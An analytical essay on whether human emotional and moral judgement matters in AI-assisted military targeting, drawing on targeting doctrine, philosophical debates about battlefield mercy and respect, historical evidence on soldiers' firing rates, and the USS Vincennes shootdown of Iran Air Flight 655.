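# Human emotional and moral judgement in decisions to use force with AI decision support

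## How people and software share the decision to strike

Military targeting means choosing whom or what to attack, matching a weapon to the target and checking the result. Armed forces increasingly do part of this work with AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer people identifications, predictions or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, where Lavender and Gospel are the best known, and the United States has used its Maven system against Iran. In the 2026 Iran campaign, AI helped the US military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That averages roughly one target every three minutes, but many people worked in parallel,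 so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target.

US military leaders maintain that a person always makes the final decision to strike. The dispute is over how meaningful that decision is when software has already done much of the searching and sorting. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

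*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) sorts decision-support systems by what they give the user. Descriptive systems filter and flag information, predictive systems forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and others recommend a course of action or nominate targets. A single system may do all of these. Older systems ran on hand-written rules, while current ones use machine learning and large language models, which can combine many sources of data at once.

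Some types of AI output are easier for a person to check than others. An analyst can compare the label "truck" with the photograph, but has no equally direct way to check a prediction that a certain man belongs to an armed group. A recommendation to strike one site before another already includes a judgement about what matters most. Zhou and Greipl (2024) advise particular caution with predictions and recommendations for use in attacks, in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

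### The law in brief

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to attacks that people plan with AI as it does to any others. Three of its rules recur in arguments about targeting. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, minimise civilian harm and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI adds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

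### One strike, step by step

The US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Staff may run several phases at once or go back to an earlier one. Drawing on documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that makes it possible to use AI more in designating targets.

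The 2018 manual includes an account of a real strike in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. The strike is a useful baseline because it took place long before the American military used machine learning in targeting, and people did nearly everything that software is now designed to do.

The task force began with the aim of denying its enemy a sanctuary in the region. A commander's guidance at this stage sets priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, the actions that subordinates may take and who may approve them. All later steps depend on this guidance, because under the doctrine a target matters only for what striking it would contribute to the objective. Software plays little part in this work. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting operational aims more an aspiration than a fact, though they think computer wargaming may influence those aims indirectly.

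Next, an intelligence manager assigned intercepted signals, human informants and aerial imagery to find and follow the target. Commanders most want help with this step. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. By May 2026, more than 179 data feeds flowed into Maven, according to GZERO Media (2026).

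*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, shows what software does with such feeds. ("Kill chain" is military slang for the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) The strike is fictional and the story's makers are critics of the technology, but they modelled it on tools that advanced militaries now use. Algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The military tracks every phone that enters the area, and an alert directs an analyst to one of the phones. The analyst can dismiss the alert but cannot notice a site that the software passed over. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun count the ordering of potential targets as an influence on the decision itself.

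The next steps are identification and vetting. In Sami Ghar, analysts studied the target until they had established a pattern in its activity. In the Airwars story, a scoring system rates how likely each resident is to belong to the opposing army on a scale from one to ten, and classifies anyone who scores seven or above as a member. The phone's owner, a man called Christo, scores seven. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook contacts are members of that army. He has phoned members six times in two weeks, and has travelled near one of the army's bases three times. A machine translation of one of his texts contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

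This evidence fits a fighter, but it also fits a fighter's cousin or a man who delivers food near the base. The analyst must confirm or reject the rating. Someone made an earlier, less visible decision by setting the threshold at seven, which determined how many civilians the system would wrongly classify as combatants.

Software may also rank a list of targets. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a defence official describes how the military might feed possible targets into a generative AI system and ask which to strike first, with people vetting the answer. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported on a tool that goes a step further by using software agents, which carry out chains of tasks with little supervision.

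The staff must then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Before the Sami Ghar strike, teams had used radio broadcasts to tell civilians to avoid activities in the area. When the target appeared outside a remote village on the night of 16 September, the task force used aerial imagery to assess the likely collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. Staff now routinely use software for this step. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, reports that more than 500 strike packages used the group's weapon-selection tools and data in fiscal year 2025. Another application, Target Workbench, can scan data for signs of civilians near a target, including people passing through. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding before it enters the collateral-damage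 check, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes.

Zhou and Greipl argue that, within this step, AI does well at tasks for which people can give it a clear goal in mathematical form, such as choosing a weapon. The evaluations that the law requires, however, depend on context and are hard to express in numbers. A program might estimate that a strike at noon would kill four bystanders and a strike at midnight one, but even a more precise estimate would not settle whether one death would be excessive for this particular target.

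Legal advice and approval come next, though lawyers may take part from the start. They advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and how a force may fire. Under the American manual, the Secretary of Defense or the President may have to approve plans against the most sensitive targets, such as those with a high probability of collateral damage. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions and said it was trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. Zhou and Greipl hold that the outputs of such software may inform a legal judgement but never replace it. The commander, or an officer authorised by the commander, then decides whether to strike.

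In Sami Ghar the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. Software can now track a moving target during this phase, alert operators when a listed person reaches a certain place and show which weapons are available. The people carrying out the attack are the last who can see that a child has walked into view, and the duty to cancel the attack matters most at that moment.

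Afterwards the task force counted eight enemy dead. A drone spotted about 25 fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and planners used the sighting to prepare further attacks. Programs can now estimate damage from imagery and contribute to after-action reports, but people still have to establish who the dead were. If they record a dead civilian as a fighter, the faulty identification will look like a success, and planners will base the next round of targeting on it.

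The time available to decide on a strike varies widely. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, while dynamic targeting covers opportunities that arise during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Under the American manual, the same general standards of diligence apply to both, but staff may know a fleeting target in less detail when they strike it.

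### Where support shades into autonomy

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Weapons with some autonomy date back to the naval mines of the nineteenth century, which exploded on contact (Georgia Tech, 2026). Blanchard and Bruun argue that the main difference between autonomous weapons and decision support is how an error causes harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on that person's ability to reject a wrong output.

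The American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator engages them, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages them independently. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out the usual terms for such arrangements. A person "in the loop" must authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" supervises and may have only a limited time to veto it. A system that is "off the loop" finds and attacks targets without human involvement.

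Suppose an operator in manual mode has five seconds to decide, and knows nothing about an approaching aircraft except the label the system has given it. The operator is formally in the loop but has no grounds to disagree with the label, so pressing the button adds hardly any judgement to the system's output. Requiring approval still differs from allowing a veto if the operator freezes, because a system that requires approval will hold its fire, while one that fires unless vetoed will shoot.

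Decisions made in seconds are the extreme case, but even with three minutes, Christo's analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. Command then quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Zhou and Greipl call a person in this position a "human rubber stamp", and Bode warns that the human in the loop may be merely "ornamental". Software can also make part of the decision in weapons that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that some of these can attack a "discrete group of potential targets", so a person might approve a formation of tanks and leave the weapon to recognise it.

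Blanchard and Bruun point out that software which relieves people of reading raw intelligence can leave them more room for higher-order thinking. A commander can spend the time saved on examining each target more closely, or on more targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written about Maven, reports that the American process now moves so fast that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly warns that technology may come to drive human decisions when people and machines work at different speeds. A user who has neither the time nor the data to check the software's output can do little more than consent to it. Zhou and Greipl propose giving users adequate time and a second source of data to check the output against.

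### Reliance, restraint and the meanings of "judgement"

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and Bode notes that it increases under the pressure and stress typical of war. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an output that one would have done better to follow. Whether someone is making either error depends on how good the system is, so a high rate of agreement with it does not prove automation bias.

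Automation bias leads to deaths and algorithm aversion prevents them only when the software is recommending an attack. If the software correctly warns that there are civilians in a building, an officer who dismisses the warning out of algorithm aversion may order a strike that kills them.

Restraint means holding back from using force, either because the law forbids it or even though the law permits it. Battlefield mercy is a special case of restraint, in which a person spares an enemy they could lawfully kill. Researchers also study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects, because someone who feels less agency over a strike may also feel less responsible for it.

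The "human judgement" that nearly everyone in this debate wants to preserve covers at least three activities. Factual assessment means working out what is true, such as whether Christo is a fighter, what the crates in the trucks contain, and who else is in the community centre. Moral weighing means deciding what the facts justify, such as whether the expected deaths would be excessive, or whether to kill a man whom the law allows one to kill. Emotional response is what the person feels while doing this. It may be compassion for the figure on the screen or revulsion at the likely result, but it may equally be fear of what "launching soon" means or anger about the last attack.

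These activities affect one another. Fear can make an ambiguous message look like a threat, and an officer usually has to recognise that someone is there before pitying them. But one activity does not always lead to another. An officer can weigh lives carefully without feeling much, or fire despite strong feelings.

Most decision-support software is built for factual assessment, but it may also affect other parts of the decision. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli systems and concludes that software now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, where it can constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement on which proportionality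 depends. Both arguments concern assessment and weighing, and leave open whether anything would be lost if the person doing the weighing felt no emotion.

Better technology weakens some arguments for keeping a person in the decision to strike more than others. The argument that machines misidentify people weakens as their accuracy improves. Better sensors don't affect the argument that machines cannot feel pity, but that argument depends on showing that pity improves decisions to use force, even though people who can feel pity can also feel fear and anger. This leaves three questions about emotion. Does a sound decision to use force require it, or are accurate facts and careful weighing enough? Does advice from a machine dull a person's compassion and revulsion, or does it calm the fear and anger that compete with them? Does international humanitarian law require anyone to feel anything?

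## Soldiers who spare an enemy: the argument that targeting needs compassion

People who think that a sound decision to use force requires emotion often point to soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected five such accounts from letters and memoirs.

The poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother in 1917 about a lone German who came running towards British troops with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if to dive into the earth. Nobody fired, because "he looked too funny", and the British soon took him prisoner. Robert Graves, sniping in the same war, saw a German through his telescopic sight, taking a bath about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the bather. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held fire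 on a man running along the top of a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he held fire because he saw this man as "visibly a fellow-creature".

Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier at Anzio in the Second World War, saw a German wander across his unit's line of fire at sunrise. The man seemed to have forgotten the war, and Trevelyan told his companion to scare him off. A sergeant objected that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

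The longest account is by Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, who crept by night to a position above the Austrian trenches and watched the men there drink their morning coffee. He took aim at a young officer. The officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He thought the war was justified and knew he had a duty to fire, but singling out one unsuspecting man and killing him seemed to him like murder. He asked his corporal whether he would do it, and the corporal refused as well.

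Shooting would have been lawful in all five cases. Walzer explains that soldiers belong to a class of people who train to fight, carry weapons and fight on command, and that they remain dangerous in that sense while they bathe or smoke. In the nineteenth century some armies tried to protect men in this position. The code Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War told troops not to fire on sentries except to drive them in. Such limits never lasted, because they favoured the larger and better-equipped army, and the weaker side would not give up ambush and surprise.

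None of the details that stopped these soldiers was militarily relevant. A soldier holding up his trousers is as much a combatant as one holding a rifle, so there is no reason for software designed to find combatants to report the trousers. But the stories are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Graves's reluctance did not save the bather, and most of the men who told these stories were professional writers recalling their most striking moments. Orwell thought this kind of thing happened all the time in war, but Walzer, who quotes him, says he doesn't know what evidence Orwell had.

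### Beyond duty, and sometimes against it

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to omit, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Walzer likens the five refusals to such acts. Renic (2019), in *Battlefield Mercy*, asks whether the comparison works, given that soldiers have a duty to kill as well as permission to do so. British army doctrine describes a "legal right and duty to fight and if necessary kill", and American military law allows the death penalty for a soldier who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops.

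Renic argues that sparing an enemy can be supererogatory, or beyond what duty requires, even when it breaks a duty to kill him. Some philosophers hold that an act cannot be supererogatory if it requires breaking a duty. Renic answers with an example from Frances Kamm, in which a woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes across a car crash and offers the victim one of her kidneys. She breaks her promise to be at lunch, but her gift is still supererogatory. Sparing an enemy can be too if the good of sparing him outweighs the duty to kill him, and Renic thinks this is possible only when the enemy poses no immediate physical threat. Sparing him is required if he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to defend himself, and if he is about to shoot someone, sparing him is unjust to the person he will shoot.

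The analogy makes mercy look less risky than it usually is. Missing lunch harms hardly anyone, but a spared soldier may kill someone the next day, as the sergeant at Anzio saw. Renic acknowledges that vulnerable enemies rarely stay vulnerable, but gives no rule for weighing the later risk to comrades.

Sparing an enemy sometimes carries little risk. In the 1991 Gulf War, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks before destroying them, to warn the crews to get out. The pilots gave up very little, since Iraq lost the tanks either way. Renic contrasts this with the "Highway of Death" in the same war, where coalition forces bombed retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours and killed about 400 without losing anyone. Most observers accepted that the attack was lawful, but many were still troubled by it.

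Renic also thinks that mercy matters even to armies that do not want enemies spared. On his account, mercy depends on the enemy's vulnerability, on empathy and on the soldier's habit of examining his own conduct, and the same traits help soldiers obey the binding rules. His example is the Australian special forces soldiers accused in 2018 of killing a bound Afghan man by kicking him off a cliff. They were highly trained and presumably knew that such a killing was a crime. If the accusations were true, Renic argues, they lacked a code of honour. He cites ICRC research that found that knowing the rules, or even approving of them, does not reliably lead fighters to follow them, and that internalised values influence fighters as strongly as the threat of punishment does.

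This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The ICRC's findings concern values in general, and nobody has shown that soldiers who spare lawful targets commit fewer crimes than those who don't. Renic himself warns that empathy can help people be cruel, since interrogators use it to find a prisoner's weak points.

### Deaths that the law permits

The cases suggest a simple argument for keeping compassion in targeting:

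1. The law permits soldiers to kill many enemies who pose no immediate threat.
2. Compassion leads some people to spare some of these enemies, and a machine that applied only the legal criteria would spare none of them.
3. On the whole, it is better that these enemies live.
4. Therefore, targeting without compassion causes deaths that it would be better to avoid.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but the philosopher Maciej Zając disputes the third. His paper *No Right To Mercy* (2020) reviews the arguments that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, by which he means the inherent worth of every person. He finds that most are really arguments about legal compliance or consequences. He accepts only the argument from mercy as both valid and distinct, but considers it much too weak to justify a ban.

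Zając's main example is Ulysses Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War. As the Confederates abandoned Richmond, Grant saw their army escaping across a bridge and did not have the heart to turn his artillery on it. He also expected to capture these troops soon. His mercy shifted the danger to his own men, who fought those troops over the following week in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant worried constantly that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas. He at least knew the wider situation and had the authority to expose his men to more risk. Low-ranking soldiers lack both, so Zając expects their acts of mercy to do more harm than good on average.

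That conclusion holds only for soldiers whose victory would be good. Zając says that soldiers on an unjust side should not be fighting at all, which may be right, but many of them do fight, and each enemy they spare is a gain. He regards the First World War, the source of three of Walzer's five cases, as unjust on both sides. He concedes that sparing a conscript there made moral sense, particularly since the habit could grow into a local truce that saved lives in both trenches.

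Zając takes the case of child soldiers even more seriously. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, was in a small unit watching a village that was a centre of Taliban activity. The other side used a child of about six as a spotter. The soldiers could kill the child, or give up the mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They never seriously considered killing the child. Zając replies that commanders could write this kind of mercy into an autonomous weapon's rules of engagement, and could allow more of it because no friendly lives would be at stake.

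Armed forces could do something similar with decision support, such as instructing the software never to nominate anyone who appears to be a child. Such a rule would be more dependable than the conscience of a tired analyst. However, it would cover only the situations its writers thought of, and nobody would have written a rule about sparing an enemy who is holding up his trousers.

### How often soldiers hold their fire

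The practical importance of the argument from mercy depends on how many people compassion saves. For decades, people who argued that most soldiers shrink from killing could cite S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in a Second World War battle fired at the enemy, and that the average was about 15%. He attributed this partly to a fear of aggression that people absorb in civilian life. He later reported that the proportion had risen to 55% in Korea. Leading military historians repeated the Second World War figures. Walzer also mentions Marshall's finding, but points out that all five of his own authors did fire.

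American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* describes how the historian Roger Spiller and a former infantry commander, Harold Leinbaugh, investigated Marshall's figures for how many soldiers fired. Marshall said the figures came from group interviews with rifle companies straight after combat. He put the number of companies at about 400 in the book, at 603 in lectures and later at "something over 500". He also said each company took two to four days, so he could not have finished 400 before late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. The assistant who travelled across Europe with him could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired, and his surviving notebooks contain no sign of the calculations. In some interview notes that Leinbaugh found in an archive, soldiers repeatedly describe firing. On Makin Island in the Pacific, where Marshall did question the survivors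 at length, the Army's published account describes "trigger-happy" men who went on shooting at trees after officers had ordered them to stop.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, adds to the doubts with an interview of Frank Brennan, who as a young officer escorted Marshall to the front in the Korean War in 1953. Brennan watched Marshall talk to enlisted men in bunkers, about half a dozen at a time, for an hour or two. Marshall took a few cryptic notes, and firing came up only incidentally. Brennan was impressed by how well the method brought out what had happened in a fight, but he did not recall a definite answer when he asked whether Marshall had tried to quantify the percentages. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure was probably a guess.

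Even if Marshall's figure for how many soldiers fired were correct, it would not show that the rest were unwilling to kill. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall could have asked each company about only one action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time. Men who did not fire might have been afraid or exhausted, had nothing to shoot at, or been following orders. Canadian infantry learned to hold their fire until it would be effective, because shooting early gave away their position and wasted ammunition.

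Engen then turned to questionnaires that Canadian officers completed during the war. According to Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), the infantry officers filled them out within a few weeks of leaving combat, and in the 161 forms Engen read, no officer complained of too little fire or of large numbers of men failing to take part. They more often complained that the men fired too much. In a later article, *Killing for their Country* (2012), Engen concludes that the theory of an innate resistance to killing has little support in evolutionary biology, psychology or military history.

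These sources make mass refusal very unlikely, at least among Canadian troops. They can't rule out occasional mercy, because a company commander in battle would hardly notice a rifleman who let one man go. So nobody knows how many lives compassion saves in this way. The argument from mercy also can't rely on the claim that most people recoil from killing.

### Respect for the person killed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow offers an argument that would stand even if no soldier had ever spared anyone. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that autonomous weapons may come to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets reliably, at least in simple settings such as naval warfare, and asks what would still be wrong with them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

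1. Anyone who intentionally kills a person, even in war, must treat him as a person in doing so.
2. To treat him as a person, someone has to recognise his humanity and judge that he is nevertheless liable to attack.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to kill with such a weapon, however accurate it is.

The first premise comes from Thomas Nagel, who held that what we do to other people should express an attitude to them and not just to the situation they are in. On this view, a soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian is both classifying that person and acknowledging that they may have a right not to be attacked.

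Sparrow himself identifies the weak point in this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away will probably have no idea who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the missile officer can still have a relationship of respect with the victims, it is hard to see why a commander who launches a robot can't. The third premise is therefore true only if the robot is more than a tool and does the killing itself.

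Sparrow then falls back on a more modest claim, that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime because of what it expresses, even though it causes him no suffering. Surveys show strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and Sparrow takes this to mean that most people think it treats human beings like vermin. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than their critics would like, though he thinks it is enough to support a treaty. The case also then depends on public feeling, which could change as people get used to the weapons.

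Zając rejects the comparison with vermin because a weapon that complied with the law would hold its fire when soldiers surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight, while vermin are never given the chance to surrender. He adds that almost every form of modern combat lacks the personal relationship Sparrow asks for. More generally, he argues that enemies have a right to be treated in certain ways but no right to control what soldiers think of them, since nobody can check a soldier's thoughts and few soldiers in history would have had the required ones.

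The point about modern combat is strong, and Sparrow's own missile officer illustrates it. The point about thoughts is less convincing. The rule against mutilating corpses governs conduct, but it exists because mutilation shows contempt, so what an act expresses can matter even when it causes no further suffering. This reasoning supports only the conventional version of Sparrow's argument.

### Emotion as a way of noticing

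A third argument treats feeling as part of good judgement. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer, makes it in a post on the ICRC's law blog. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, calls emotions indispensable to moral evaluation, intuition and self-control, and says that empathy and caution help people to perceive nuance where distinction and proportionality are hard to apply. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

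1. Good decisions about force depend on noticing morally important features of a situation, and nobody can list all of these in advance.
2. People notice such features partly through emotions such as empathy and caution.
3. Machines have no emotions.
4. Therefore, people must make these decisions, and AI should only assist them.

Lussu's story fits the second premise fairly well. His unit had attacked the Austrian trenches so often without success that they had come to seem lifeless to him, the refuge of "mysterious and terrible beings". But the sight of men drinking coffee corrected this false picture, rather than the fellow feeling that came with the sight or just after it. Fellow feeling can also mislead. Walzer imagines a soldier who sits in his bath thinking only about how many enemies he will kill in the next battle. He thinks an ordinary soldier is unlikely to be like this, but a sniper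 cannot tell whether the man he sees is.

Wilson grants that emotions can lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty, but replies that AI is no more predictable than people, because its workings are often opaque even to its users. That is a reason not to replace people with machines, but it does not show that a compassionate person judges better than a dispassionate one, as the second premise requires. Wilson supports that premise by citing other scholars who share it, and does not compare how the two kinds of people decide.

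Zając discusses the related case of a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war. Most people would object to sending him into combat, and Zając thinks this is because they expect him to break the rules eventually, with horrifying results. If they could be certain that he never would, they would object only to his inner life, not to his actions. This seems right about a soldier who follows every rule, though it doesn't settle whether anyone could follow rules as open-ended as proportionality without feeling something for the people at risk. Wilson's claim then depends on the factual question of whether people with ordinary emotions notice more of what matters. Emotions do direct attention, but they include anger and fear, and anger has driven soldiers to atrocities.

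### What drone crews feel

Drone operators are a useful test of whether distance removes emotion, because many of them kill from another continent without being in danger themselves. Critics have warned that the work would create a "PlayStation mentality". Renic thinks the evidence points closer to the opposite, because the crews watch their targets on video. He borrows the term "distant intimacy" for this.

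Brandon Bryant, who operated Predator drones from 2005 to 2011, described waiting for a group of men to go to bed and then killing them in their sleep, and called it "cowardly murder". A British Reaper drone operator destroyed a truck while trying to kill two suspected members of Islamic State. When the men came back to look at the wreck, the operator felt sorry for them, because his own father used to take him out in trucks. As the next missile came in, one of the men threw himself on top of the other. Both died, and the operator came to believe they were father and son.

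In a survey that drew on interviews with 141 intelligence analysts and officers involved in remote combat operations, three-quarters reported "negative, disruptive emotions" such as grief, remorse and sadness. These are self-reports, and they don't show how the same people would have felt in an infantry platoon. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a screen makes killing feel like a game.

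Renic notes that the targets died in every case he describes, despite what the operators felt. A drone operator may refuse to fire, but faces pressure to fire from commanders and from troops on the ground who may be in danger if the target lives. Renic suspects that some operators suffer because they wanted to show mercy and did not, and says this needs more research.

Renic connects this with moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when their actions in war conflict with their moral values. Most definitions assume that the person did or witnessed something wrong. Renic wants to include killings that were lawful and permissible, and gives the example of a 22-year-old American in Afghanistan who shot a boy of about 13. The boy was firing an assault rifle at him and his comrades. More than three years later, the American still said, "You know it's wrong." The example supports the wider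 definition, but it doesn't fit the rest of Renic's theory. He says that sparing the boy would have been supererogatory (good but not required), although by his own test it is unjust to spare an enemy who poses an imminent danger.

### Approving a target without seeing it

The drone crews had watched the people they killed, and the soldiers in Walzer's stories had also watched their enemies. Graves saw his through a telescopic sight from 700 yards away, which suggests that seeing the person matters more than being close to him. An analyst who works from a machine's recommendation may have no such view. In the Airwars story, the analyst's information about Christo is a phone, a score of seven and a machine-translated text message. The analyst is as capable of compassion as Lussu was, but a score doesn't show a person doing something ordinary, like the enemy Lussu saw lighting a cigarette.

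The argument from mercy is therefore much weaker when applied to the person approving a strike. It applies better to people who still see the target, such as the aircrew who carry out the strike, and to commanders, who can show mercy through policy by setting a higher threshold or excluding some kinds of target. The argument also depends on what the software replaces. Decision support removes an opportunity for compassion when an analyst who used to watch a man for weeks now reads a summary of his phone records, but not when it assists gunners who shell a grid reference and have never seen the people they kill.

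Anthony Pfaff, an ethicist at the US Army War College, extends the argument from respect to decision support in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge. He thinks a person who decides to kill, or who acts on the software's output, maintains respect for those affected, even though the machine now stands between them. Anyone who accepts the missile officer case will find this hard to deny, but it is less obvious when the approval takes a few seconds. Pfaff compares targeting with a trial, where a human judge can realise halfway through a hearing that something unforeseen is relevant, and this leaves room for mercy. An approver working quickly through a list has no time to realise such a thing.

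Pfaff also argues that accuracy can be a form of respect. He reasons that if a principle sometimes benefits a person and never harms him, those who follow it are acting for his sake, so using a system that reduces wrongful deaths can show respect for everyone it might affect. The requirement that it never harm him is hard to meet, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still put some people in more danger than before, such as men who often phone cousins in the enemy's army.

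The argument from perception applies most directly to decision support, because it concerns what the decision-maker can notice. If feeling helps people see what matters, it can do so only with the material they are shown, which the software has already selected for its bearing on whether the target is a combatant. An armed force could require approvers to watch footage of the person before they decide. This would use some of the time the software is meant to save, and it would give more people memories like the Reaper operator's.

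## The USS Vincennes and the objection that human judgement is unreliable

The case for compassion rests on examples of people who noticed something true about an enemy, but frightened people also notice things that aren't there. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's own computers recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

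The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives a detailed official account. It contains the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by the two senior officers who reviewed it. The ship's data tapes recorded second by second what the radar detected, what the consoles displayed and which buttons the operators pressed, so Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with what had been on their screens.

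### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1987 American warships escorted tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In the days before Flight 655, intelligence reports warned of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, where airliners and military aircraft shared an airfield.

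On the morning of 3 July an Iranian gunboat fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser closed in on a group of gunboats and opened fire at about 10.13, Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later. While it was in the air, one of the ship's guns jammed. The captain, Will Rogers, turned hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire, and the ship heeled sharply.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, gave it a track number and followed it. Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed. These screens could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read the numbers on an individual console to find out whether an aircraft was climbing.

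The crew's first error was to identify the airliner as an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The airliner answered in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use, and the ship's main radar system recorded that reply throughout. But a petty officer querying the aircraft from a separate device also got a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced that it was an F-14. The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. He had set his device to the range of the airfield, and the setting did not move with the airliner, so he may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The Mode II reply appeared only once, or possibly twice. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

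The ship broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. Headquarters agreed, provided he warned it first. At 20 miles the crew were tense and mistaken, but Rogers was still looking for reasons not to shoot, and he held his fire because the aircraft was giving off none of the radar signals he would have expected from an attacker.

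The second error began when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed data to the air-defence team, started reporting that it was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. He repeated the report whenever the ship's internal circuit was free, so that officers busy with the gunboats would not forget the aircraft, and by the end he was yelling. Rogers's adviser on air threats had the same numbers on his console but passed the report on without looking at them. "I had no reason to doubt them", he later said of the men who reported to him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own display and relied on this adviser. He turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

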